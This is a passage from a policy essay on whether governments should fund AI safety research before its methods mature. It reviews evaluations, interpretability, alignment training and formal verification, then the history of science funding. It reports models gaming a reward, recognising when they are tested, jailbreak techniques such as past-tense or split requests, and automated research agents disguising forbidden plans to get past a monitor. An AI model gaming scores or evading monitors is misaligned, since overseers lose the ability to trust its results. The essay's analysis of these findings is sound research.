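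Explanations also often fail to carry over to new inputs, and small changes in an experiment's setup can produce a different explanation. *The Dead Salmons* is a position paper that collects failures, so it shows that they occur across many methods but not how often a typical finding is wrong. Bengio and colleagues make the milder criticism that these techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

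Interpretability practitioners don't fully agree on what they're looking for. Some want the one true account of how a model computes its answer. Others want only a simplified account that predicts what the model does when somebody intervenes, and *The Dead Salmons* takes this view. The survey reflects the split. Analysing a model's features and circuits, a central branch of the field, got 3.43 for importance and had the second-highest disagreement of any area. Validating and applying interpretability methods got 4.38, with some of the lowest disagreement. The seven or eight people who scored each area may disagree about what interpretability has achieved so far, but they seem to agree that its achievements should be checked.

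### Alignment training: works on average, fails under pressure

Alignment training is more like a drug than a clinical trial because it changes a model's behaviour. The four tests therefore apply to claims that it has worked. Bengio and colleagues consider the most common kind, training on people's ratings, an effective way to teach useful behaviour, but they warn that too much of it can make a model flattering or even deceptive.

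It's hard to know whether training has changed how a model behaves in general or only how it behaves during tests. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a joint study of training meant to stop models from secretly acting against their developers' wishes. The training also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test. The training may still have worked, but a lower rate of bad behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

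Safety training also carries over poorly to situations that developers didn't train for. Users have got round it by writing in a language that was rare in the training data, putting a harmful request in the past tense, or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Such attacks succeed less often than they used to, but Bengio and colleagues still call the success rate relatively high. This is a good result if the goal is fewer bad answers in everyday use, but it offers little protection against a determined criminal, who can keep trying until something works.

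Outsiders have trouble repeating this research on the most capable models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Navaie examined ten alignment papers, four of them on training with human feedback, and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. This pilot is suggestive at best. With a sample that small, the true proportion of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and new papers are unlikely to cite replications because nobody has had time to carry them out. Picking papers that were a few years old and looking for later attempts to repeat them would have been more informative.

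In the same pilot, nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations properly, which counts against the idea that the field routinely oversells its work. But only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. All four were about red-teaming or robustness, and none of the papers on human-feedback training or interpretability reported such results.

People also disagree about how an AI system should behave on political or moral questions, whereas doctors testing a heart drug all want fewer deaths. Developers can train a model to take several viewpoints into account, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each gets. Better experiments won't remove that disagreement, so a method's maturity shouldn't depend on resolving it.

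### Mathematical guarantees: strong proofs about small claims

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input, which no number of tests can do. It would also be easy to repeat, since anyone with the right software can check the steps. By that standard, formal verification is the most mature of the four methods, and engineers already use it on ordinary software.

Safe behaviour is hard to specify precisely enough to prove. An engineer can state exactly that a program must never divide by zero, but nobody knows how to write "do not help anyone build a weapon" as a formula, because whether an answer helps depends on who receives it and what they already know. A correct proof about a badly chosen formula would give little assurance of safety. Size is another obstacle, since researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, but the leading models have billions or trillions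 of internal values. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviour, of the kind that engineers in mature safety-critical industries must often give.

The 11 specialists who rated formal verification in the survey gave it average scores of 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, so they thought it fairly useful but had only moderate expectations of what a modest investment would achieve. The near-even split over verifiable AI systems, a closely related area, may reflect disagreement about whether researchers can ever state the right properties to verify, which is hard to settle by trying for a year or two.

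The table compares the four methods with a clinical trial.

| Method | Measures what it claims to? | Do other teams get the same result? | Predicts behaviour outside the test? | Do practitioners agree on good work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | Yes, if random and blinded | Usually, for large trials | Fairly well, for similar patients | Largely |
| Evaluations | Partly; shortcuts and test awareness distort scores | Often for published benchmarks, less for red-teaming | Weakly outside similar tasks | On its value more than on its standards |
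| Interpretability | Often unclear; some methods give findings in random networks | Results vary with small choices | Often not | Little, except on the need for validation |
| Alignment training | Improves observed behaviour; the cause is uncertain | Hard to check on leading models | Fairly well in ordinary use, poorly under attack | Partly; people dispute the goal as well |
| Mathematical guarantees | Yes for the stated property, which may not be safety | Yes | Only where the assumptions hold | On proofs, but not on their promise for AI |

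### Maturity and tractability are different things

O'Brien and colleagues measured tractability by asking respondents how far they agreed that about $10 million more over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in an area. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method isn't ready. The researchers counted an area as important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of damage.

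Nine areas stood out as important but much less tractable.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain and development process | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4 |
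| Protecting model weights (the values a model learned in training) and their keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Isolating the computers that models run on | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Using teams of AI systems to train a more capable one safely | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |

Six of the nine are security problems, and security engineers have long had well-tested ways of controlling access and protecting keys. These areas probably scored low because the work spans chips, data centres and software, and $10 million would pay for little of it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest bigger programmes lasting several years. Waiting for the methods to mature would do little to make the work smaller or less expensive.

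Evaluation methodology shows the reverse. Its methods are immature, but the specialists thought that money would improve them quickly. It got 4.20 for tractability from 15 people, and several respondents wanted to borrow ways of checking validity from experimental psychology. They were rating their own fields, and researchers usually think their field could use more money. But they didn't rate everything highly, which makes the pattern a bit more believable than the individual scores.

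### A threshold that a government could observe

Since the methods differ so much, "wait for mature methods" could mean waiting a few years for better evaluations of software skills or waiting indefinitely for a proof that a general-purpose model is safe. A government that wanted to wait would have to name the method, say what it meant to use the method for, and state in advance what evidence would end the wait. That evidence could take this form:

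- **Controls.** Researchers plant a known flaw in one model and leave it out of another. The method finds the flaw in the first and reports nothing in the second. For interpretability, a randomised network can serve as an extra blank.
- **Replication.** Auditors draw 30 published studies at random. Within two years of publication, teams with no tie to the original researchers have reproduced the main result of at least half.
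- **Forecasts.** Before a model's release, evaluators register a prediction of how often it will misbehave in use. Over several releases, their predictions beat a simple guess, such as the previous model's rate.
- **Scoring.** Reviewers who grade the same studies separately, using the same written criteria, mostly give the same grades.

The figure of one half is a judgement, and a government could reasonably choose another, but it should choose before seeing the results. Of the four conditions, scoring looks the easiest to meet. Navaie drew up criteria for grading a study 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles, including openness and independent replication. A trial on eight alignment papers produced an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that the criteria are clear enough to use, but not that alignment researchers accept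 them.

Forecasts are probably the hardest condition to meet, because evaluators would need companies' records of how people use their models. Forecasts would also work only for behaviour common enough to count. No government should wait for a catastrophe to test a forecast, so for the rarest and worst harms, evaluators would have to judge a method by how well it predicts milder failures of a similar kind.

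How much of this a government should demand depends on what it wants to do with the method. Navaie argues that the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the harm from being wrong gets worse. An official who relies on a method to clear a powerful model for release should want all four conditions met. Requiring all four for a research grant would be circular, since the grant would pay for the controls and replications. It makes more sense to require applicants to say which of the four the method currently fails and what result would show an improvement.

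Any decision that a method is mature should also name the range of models for which it holds, and evaluators should have to requalify the method when a new model falls outside that range. Unlike crash-test laboratories, AI evaluators have to worry that next year's models will exceed what their tests can measure. METR's time horizon was a reasonable measure for models that could do a few hours' work, but it became unreliable for the strongest models when they passed 16 hours.

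## The argument for waiting

The best case for waiting rests on three claims about how science develops and how governments spend. The first is that directed money does little for a field that lacks the basic ideas to use it. The second is that the same money will buy more later, when researchers have better tools and can study the AI systems that actually pose the danger. The third is that a programme that starts too early acquires staff and grant-holders who will defend it even if it disappoints. None of this requires researchers to prove their methods before they get a grant. If all three claims are right, a government loses little by waiting and keeps its options, but may get stuck with the wrong programme if it starts now.

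Waiting in this sense still allows some research. Alignment researchers could apply for ordinary grants, and computer scientists would go on working on neighbouring problems. The argument is only against ring-fenced funding, and it depends mainly on the claims that the field is not yet ripe and that research will be more productive later. If early money can make a field ripe, or if research won't get much cheaper, a government gains little by waiting, even if programmes are hard to close.

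### Whether a field must be ripe before money helps

The best-known statement of the ripeness claim is *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), an essay published in *Minerva* a year earlier by a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Weinberg wanted a way to rank fields as different as oceanography and particle physics. He proposed two questions that only specialists can answer: whether the field is ready for exploitation, and whether its scientists are competent. Three more questions ask whether the field serves a useful technology, illuminates neighbouring sciences or improves human welfare. Weinberg cared more about these three, which concern the field's value to outsiders. But he called readiness and competence necessary for large-scale public support in a sequel, which appears with the essay in the National Institutes of Health's anthology for grant managers, *Science,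 Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*.

Weinberg tried his criteria on five fields. The one most like AI safety research is behavioural science, in which he included psychology, sociology, anthropology and economics. He thought its people able and its subject relevant to every part of human life, but he doubted that they knew how to attack their most important problems. He approved of the field's tiny budget because the field lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure". An advocate of waiting could say the same of alignment, where researchers disagree about whether success with present models is evidence about future ones. Weinberg's example of a premature start was fusion power, on which the United States began a fairly large programme in 1952 because people thought controlled fusion was much closer than it turned out to be.

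Weinberg recognised, though, that ripeness is hard to judge. Only experts in a field can say whether it is ready, but on funding panels they tend to recommend more money for their own subject. He complained that the panels acted as judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant, and he wanted scientists from neighbouring fields to sit on them. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues has the same weakness because it relies on experts judging their own field.

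Weinberg's own grades proved only partly reliable. He gave molecular biology top marks for readiness, and the next few decades proved him right. He also thought the time was very ripe for reactors that would use the earth's nearly unlimited uranium and thorium, and expected engineers to be able to develop them within ten or fifteen years, though he admitted he wasn't impartial about nuclear energy. Sixty years later, such reactors still supply almost none of the world's electricity. In *Two open letters*, Weisskopf and Weinberg (1964) disagreed about particle physics, which Weinberg had marked down as remote from the rest of science. Victor Weisskopf, then head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, accepted all three tests of outside value but rejected the grade, because the field had found structure inside the particles that make up all ordinary matter. Two eminent physicists shared a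 set of criteria and still disagreed about physics, so officials will struggle to apply it to alignment.

The criteria also matter mainly for big projects, because Weinberg thought hard choices arose only when a science needed a substantial amount of a country's resources. He accepted that an unready field could have a small budget. AISI gets less than half of one per cent of DSIT's research and development money. Weinberg's reasoning would count against multiplying that budget many times over, but it gives little reason to abolish it.

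Supporters of early funding can also draw on his sequel, where Weinberg argued that research serving a goal outside science should be counted as part of the cost of reaching that goal, and should compete with other ways of reaching it. His example was slowing population growth in India, where a government with $200 million a year could study fertility or distribute existing contraceptives. AI safety research should likewise compete with inspectors, better computer security and restrictions on what companies may release. Unripe research is a poor choice if those alternatives work well, but the case for it is stronger if they don't, which AISI's doubts about current safety techniques make more likely.

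#### The finalization thesis

Three German scholars, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, developed a theory to support the ripeness claim in the 1970s. They used "finalization", from the Latin for purpose or end, to mean the point at which economic, social or political goals start to guide a science's theories, not just the use of its finished results. *Finalization in science* (Krohn, Schäfer and colleagues, 1983) divides the life of a discipline into three phases. In the first, scientists explore without a theory strong enough to show which problems matter. In the second, they have such a theory and work on developing it. In the third, the theory is more or less complete, and society can decide what scientists should apply it to and extend it towards.

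Fluid mechanics, one of the book's case studies, illustrates this. Physicists had the basic equations for the flow of viscous fluids by the 1840s but could seldom solve them. When engineers began to build aircraft, they needed to know the drag on a wing, and that need shaped much of the theory that followed. On this view, a government can't simply order a theory of safe AI, because nobody has the equivalent of those equations.

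The thesis caused a bitter argument in Germany from 1976 to 1982. Critics feared that it would put free inquiry under the control of whichever interests were dominant. Philosophers also doubted that the "completed" theories on which it depended existed in any interesting sense, since even the best theories may need revision. This doubt is a problem for anyone who wants to use completeness as a signal to start spending.

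The thesis doesn't really imply that governments should wait. Its proponents thought that a field could take up outside problems while it was still exploring, and that these problems could bring it money and institutions. They thought scientists were hardest to redirect in the middle phase, when a successful theory was setting their agenda. Böhme and his co-authors also named ways for social goals to enter a science that don't depend on theoretical maturity. Fields like psychology, for example, are willing to settle for describing how something functions without a full causal explanation. Alignment is probably in the exploring phase, so a government could fund experiments on a problem it cares about, but it would be unwise to promise voters a theory by a certain date.

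Fermentation, which the book discusses alongside fluid mechanics, is a good example of a practical problem that arose before the relevant science was mature. In 1856 a distiller in Lille asked Louis Pasteur why some of his vats of beet alcohol were going sour. Pasteur had no mature science of microbiology to apply, and his work on such questions helped to create it.

#### Immature fields under pressure

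Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science, gave a more worrying reason for caution. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), he argued that researchers in a mature field have learned its common errors, often by making them, and have developed routine checks. Researchers in an immature field lack both the experience and the checks. If a government presses them for results, they tend to adopt the outward signs of a mature science, such as statistics and technical vocabulary, and officials may mistake weak findings for facts. The interpretability probes that found film-review sentiment in a randomly initialised network fit this description rather well, since they had proper accuracy scores but lacked the control that would have exposed the problem.

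Ravetz's argument is the best support for W2, the worry that officials will trust a weak test, but it too is weaker against grants than against official testing. A grant-holder who studies when a method fails can succeed by reporting those failures. Researchers discovered the problem with probes through interpretability research, and they would probably have discovered it later if nobody had funded that research.

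### Whether later research will be more productive

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for delay in online debates a few years before ChatGPT appeared. He saw AI as an industry much like others, whose engineers would notice problems and have time to fix them. He argued that researchers would know far more once they could see what dangerous systems looked like, and that resources saved today could grow in the meantime. As long as society got a clear warning, it could then move a great deal of money and talent to the problem.

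Hanson made an exception for "foom", a scenario he thought unlikely, in which one AI system improves so quickly that a small group controlling it could take over the world within months. Preparation would then have to come early, because there might be no useful warning. He also accepted that a few people should work on AI risk straight away, to keep watch and alert everyone else. He opposed spending much more than that, and he advised funders to discount appeals from people who would receive the money.

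His case assumes that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, and hardly on how long people have. Critics replied that this is often false in research. Fifty good physicists could not have produced general relativity fifty times as fast as Einstein, because each idea depended on the one before. Some also doubted the gains from saving. If a frightening event would bring in plenty of money anyway, the scarce resource at that point would be people with years of experience, and saving money beforehand would not have produced them.

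Hanson's trade is also difficult for a finance ministry because DSIT can carry so little money into the next year. Whatever DSIT withholds from AI safety mostly goes to another programme or back to HM Treasury. A government could still promise to spend more later, but that would be a political commitment with no saved money behind it.

Hanson's advice also depends on whether the warning has come. He thought that human-level AI was nowhere near, and said he would happily bet against a forecast that gave a 15 per cent chance of AI making human labour obsolete within ten years, a bet that remains open. But he wanted resources to move when signs of trouble appeared, and the flaws that AI models found in PHP and AISI's letter about oversight look like the signs he had in mind. He might discount the letter as self-interested, but he couldn't dismiss the PHP flaws for that reason.

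#### Ten alignment failures and five AI researchers

The strongest recent support for delay comes from an experiment in automating safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that already had benchmarks. The failures included flattery, deception, invented facts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. Two of the three researchers had posts with Anthropic, the company whose AI model did the work.

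For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small open model with that method. A separate program scored the retrained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers and from training on benchmark data.

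The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the new training closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark would have closed a quarter of its gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. The geometric mean is zero if any fraction is zero, so a large gain on one benchmark can't hide a lack of progress on another, as it could in an ordinary average. Chen and colleagues also rejected a method if the retrained model did clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

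The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all of the simulated conversations, up to five turns long, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. The failures did not disappear, however. In two side experiments on flattery, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

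For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each got one noisy score, the highest score would on average overstate the method's true performance by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The researchers acknowledge this bias and don't claim a direct comparison.

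Human guidance didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. An agent used about $4 an hour in computing charges for the language model, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips for training. An average Alignment Project award would pay for several hundred such runs, though the project also covers problems that nobody could give these agents.

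In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, so the score was no longer an independent check.

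#### What the agents could not supply

This is good evidence for W4 for known, measurable failures. If a government had paid university teams to reduce flattery in small models a few years ago, it would probably have paid far more for similar results. Chen and colleagues don't extend the claim to research that people find hard to judge. They also didn't test whether the improvements last when a developer trains the model further for other tasks, as a company normally would. Their check on general ability could detect only clear losses in three areas, so it could have missed smaller losses or losses elsewhere.

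A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these involved resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score, but some agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. The true rate could be higher because the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers warn that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself.

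Supporters of early funding can reply that the agents were cheap because other people had already done the expensive work. Someone had to define each failure, build several benchmarks for it and check that they measured the right behaviour. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their results didn't generalise. The agents also relied on earlier research into remedies. Nearly all their methods for reducing flattery built on an approach from 2023, and many of those for preventing jailbreaks used an interpretability finding from 2024. In a single trial, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap they closed from 29 to 21 per cent.

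Agents may eventually build the benchmarks too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. But people would have to check that test, and an automated researcher is most dangerous where they can't tell good work from bad. Rare failures are a particular problem because an agent needs a way to measure a failure before it can reduce it. The study is therefore a reason to delay some spending on remedies and to bring forward spending on ways to check them. That fits the optimism about evaluation methodology in O'Brien and colleagues' survey.

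People who expect AI to change the world slowly needn't favour delay either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They still recommend more funding for research into AI's risks, although their outlook would fit Hanson's advice. They want to change what that research studies, because they think safety researchers concentrate on what models can do and pay too little attention to what happens afterwards, such as how criminals use AI. They would presumably dislike an earmark that fixed the present research agenda in place, but they don't ask governments to wait for mature methods.

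### Whether early programmes become hard to stop

A government often finds it harder to stop a research programme than to start one, although some supporters of AI safety research argue the reverse and conclude that starting is the safer mistake. Once people earn their living from a subject, they have a reason to defend it, and they may be the only ones who know enough to say whether it is working. The problem is worse in an immature field, where researchers can nearly always present a disappointing result as a reason for more research. Weinberg similarly wrote, in the sequel that the National Institutes of Health reprinted, that big science had acquired the same drive to expand as any other government activity.

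The evidence from AI programmes is limited and mixed. AISI has kept its funding through two changes of purpose and then received a large increase, which might mean it has become hard to cut or that ministers still find it useful. The NSF could end its programme on safe learning systems far more easily. The danger probably depends on the form of the reserve, because a permanent institute creates more defenders than a round of three-year grants.

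A government can also give a programme an expiry date, but a date alone may not end the funding, because Congress often funds programmes whose authorisation has lapsed. Defenders can be useful, since a programme that nobody will fight for is easy to cut in its second year, before the research has had time to show results. They are a problem only if the programme deserves to close, which depends on whether early research is any good.

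### What happened when Congress declared war on cancer

The US National Cancer Act of 1971 is a useful test because Congress passed it despite warnings that the science wasn't ready. Campaigners led by the philanthropist Mary Lasker had argued that a cure mainly needed money, will and the kind of planning behind the moon landings. Some hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976. The Act authorised about $1.5 billion over three years and let the director of the National Cancer Institute send his budget request straight to the president. The institute's annual budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to about $760 million in 1976.

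Many biologists objected that nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort against cancer to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The remark is best known from Siddhartha Mukherjee's history of cancer, *The Emperor of All Maladies* (2010), published almost forty years after the debate, so the wording may not be exact. Spiegelman also studied tumour viruses with money from the National Cancer Institute, which suggests that he objected to a crash programme more than to early funding itself. Weinberg had made a similar argument in 1963. He expected molecular biology to provide the insights needed to solve cancer, and wanted it to have as much public money as it could absorb.

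The clearest case of directed research predated the Act. In 1964 Congress gave the National Cancer Institute $10 million to look for viruses that cause leukaemia in people. This grew into the Special Virus Cancer Program, which was spending roughly $50 million a year by the early 1970s. Its managers borrowed planning methods from the defence and space industries. They charted the steps from finding a human cancer virus to making a vaccine, and bought the research for each step by contract. The plan assumed that such viruses caused a substantial share of human cancers, which nobody had shown.

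In 1974 a committee led by Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, published a severe review. It criticised the programme for concentrating money on a small circle of scientists, some of whom helped oversee contracts they benefited from, and for giving outside reviewers too little say. The committee also thought biologists had known too little at the start to justify such a narrow target. The institute opened the programme to wider review and by about 1980 had ended it as a separate operation.

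Advocates of waiting can fairly say that this bears out their predictions. The human leukaemia vaccine never arrived, and the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. The contracts had also created the kind of constituency these advocates warn about, though a single critical review began to break it up.

Yet research on tumour viruses transformed biology. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered that some of these viruses carry an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, which many biologists had thought impossible. The enzyme became a basic tool of genetic engineering. In 1976 a team led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in chickens. This meant that cancer can begin when one of a cell's own genes goes wrong, which was a good part of the knowledge that the critics of 1971 had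 said was missing. AIDS, which appeared in 1981, is caused by a virus of the same family as these tumour viruses. Virologists already knew how to find and grow such viruses, and they identified the cause within about three years.

It is hard to say how much the earmarks contributed. Temin and Baltimore made their discovery before the Act, and ordinary grants paid for much of the best work, so a supporter of waiting can argue that generous funding for basic biology would have been enough. But the virus programme also supplied laboratories with viruses and enzymes that would have been expensive for each to produce alone, and the war on cancer paid for a great deal of molecular biology that might otherwise have gone unfunded. The planned effort to develop a vaccine failed, but the money that scientists could use to follow up unexpected findings was fairly productive.

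American regulators approved imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by a faulty gene in one form of leukaemia, in 2001, thirty years after the National Cancer Act. Researchers had first found a version of that gene in a mouse leukaemia virus. If alignment takes anywhere near as long, a government that waits for the basic knowledge could easily get it too late, and a government that starts now might also get it too late.

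## The argument for funding research before the methods exist

Waiting for better methods makes sense only if somebody else is developing them, and supporters of early funding doubt that enough people are. They also think researchers must do some of the work in sequence, so more money later can't make up for a late start. Even if both points are true, they may justify only a small reserve, because later research may be much more productive.

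### Where methods come from

A method matures when people use it, find out how it fails and fix it, so if every funder waited for methods to mature, none would. Interpretability researchers learned to compare a trained model with a randomised copy because they had run many experiments without that check. METR could measure time horizons only after paying skilled people to work through its tasks.

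But AI companies, charities and ordinary grant programmes all pay for some safety research, so a government that waits may get better methods at other people's expense. The premise that research needs money before its methods mature (E2) shows that somebody must pay early, but not that the state must.

The best reason for the state to pay is that some of the work has no other likely funder. Replication is probably an example, because a company gains little from checking a competitor's result and academics get less credit for repeating an experiment than for publishing a new one. A government that waits for outside teams to reproduce half of the published results before funding the research could wait indefinitely if nobody pays those teams.

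### Steps that money cannot shorten

However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth floor before they finish the ninth. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) uses this example in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* to explain what he calls serial depth. If deep research also has to proceed in stages, a funder who starts late can hire more people but can't have them work on all the stages at once.

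Suppose one team needs a year to build a test for a new failure, another then needs two years to develop a remedy, and outsiders need two more to reproduce the result, for a total of five years. A budget ten times as large might pay for ten such projects at once, but it wouldn't finish any of them in six months. A country that lacks researchers also has to train them, and a doctorate alone takes three or four years.

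Ord was less certain of this argument than of any other in his essay. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how far ahead of a deadline the research would have to start. AI may shorten some of the stages, since automated researchers have already found remedies for well-measured failures within two days. Even if the whole sequence takes a long time, only its first stage needs funding now. A government could fund the tests this year and decide about the remedies once the tests exist.

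### What companies pay for and what they leave out

Safety research often costs a lot before it produces anything, and much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives both as reasons why leading AI companies do too little safety research. Suppose five companies sell similar models, and one of them could spend £10 million on a technique that would save each of the five £4 million in accidents. The industry would save £20 million, but the company that paid would be £6 million worse off, so it would rather wait for a rival to pay.

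Trout describes other incentives that have the same effect. Companies competing for market share invest in whatever wins customers. A serious accident would hurt the whole industry's reputation, but the company that caused it would bear only part of that harm. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

One objection to public funding is that companies already do a great deal of safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute (the processing power it uses for research) in one week of 2026. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of that year. If research used half of that, which is only a guess, 6 per cent would be about $170 million in three months,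 or roughly twice AISI's original budget for the whole year. Anthropic's estimate is also rough, because staff labelled the work as best they could and covered only one week. Still, public money on the present scale would make little difference if it bought the same kind of research.

Public funding could make more difference where companies have little to gain. A company has commercial reasons to stop its chatbot from inventing facts, because customers notice. It has much less reason to publish the weaknesses of its own tests or to help outsiders check its claims. Company budgets can also disappear quickly. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured, over the next four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people, but it dissolved the team responsible in less than a year.

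Even a clear market failure needn't lead to a ring-fenced public budget. Trout would prefer a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. That insurer would pay for accidents, so it would have a reason to fund research into preventing them, and no other science would lose public money. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, and so might be expected to favor this solution. Its main weakness is that an insurer has to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, and the methods for doing that don't exist yet. E3, the claim that too little of this research will happen without a reserve, is therefore fairly convincing for independent checking but much less so for remedies that companies want anyway.

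### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on when to do the work

Ord gave one of the best reasons to delay. He argued that people are nearsighted about time, so the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Somebody might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

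Ord thought work that corrects a field's direction, builds lasting skills or brings in more people was better done early, when it could plausibly be worth ten times as much as usual. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later, although he warned that a movement could grow so fast that it lost its values or collapsed. For a public funder, the closest equivalents to such work are doctorates, shared equipment and better tests, which remain useful even if the danger differs from the one people expected. Ord accepted early research on specific problems mainly when it would show whether a risk was credible or persuade more scientists to take it seriously.

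He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. He recommended about a decade of groundwork before a shift towards direct research, and that decade ended in 2024. Anyone who accepts the whole essay, including its forecasts, should now want to fund a good deal of direct research.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is a reason to start sooner. If it arrives late, many people will have had time to work on the problem, but if it arrives early, only those already working on it can help. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher is worth a hundred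 times as much in the smaller group.

To compare extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that, Cotton-Barratt multiplied three ratios:

value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon / relevance to later) × (total effort on later / total effort on soon)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the early scenario was less likely. He then tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more work in future. It replaces the last two ratios with the ratio of past effort on the two problems. The median guess for that ratio was 3, which gave a result of 0.66,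 so work on the later scenario came out about one and a half times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth probably lay between them.

The inputs are too uncertain for anyone to rely on either answer. Between five and eight people estimated each ratio. Using their lowest guesses throughout the first model gives 0.12, and using their highest gives 153. Conditions have also changed since 2015 in ways that partly cancel out. Many people now consider early arrival far more likely, which makes work aimed at that scenario more valuable. But total effort has grown enormously, and on Cotton-Barratt's assumption a field with ten times the resources gets a tenth as much from each extra pound. Companies' large spending therefore weakens his case for adding public money, at least for the kind of research companies do.

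Cotton-Barratt also warned that preparing for an unlikely early arrival of dangerous AI will usually look like a waste afterwards, and that if people have sounded too sure of the date, the public may ignore them when the danger does come. A minister who justified a reserve by predicting dangerous AI in a particular year would be taking the same risk.

### A two-period example

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these disagreements interact. A government has a fixed budget for AI safety research and spends a share *s* of it now and the rest later. Late money is *m* times as productive as early money, because researchers will have better tools and more relevant systems to study, but it has a chance *q* of coming too late to help. Early research also improves late research by an amount that depends on *g*. If *g* is 1, for example, spending a tenth of the budget early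 makes late money 10 per cent more productive.

value = s + (1 − q) × m × (1 − s) × (1 + g × s)

If the government spent everything now, the value would be 1. If *m* is 3 and *q* is 0.4, a pound spent later is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 pounds spent now, before counting any help from early research. The table gives the early share with the highest value in several cases, all with *m* at 3.

| Chance that late money is too late (*q*) | Help from early work (*g*) | Best early share | Value at that share | Value of waiting entirely |
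|---|---|---|---|---|
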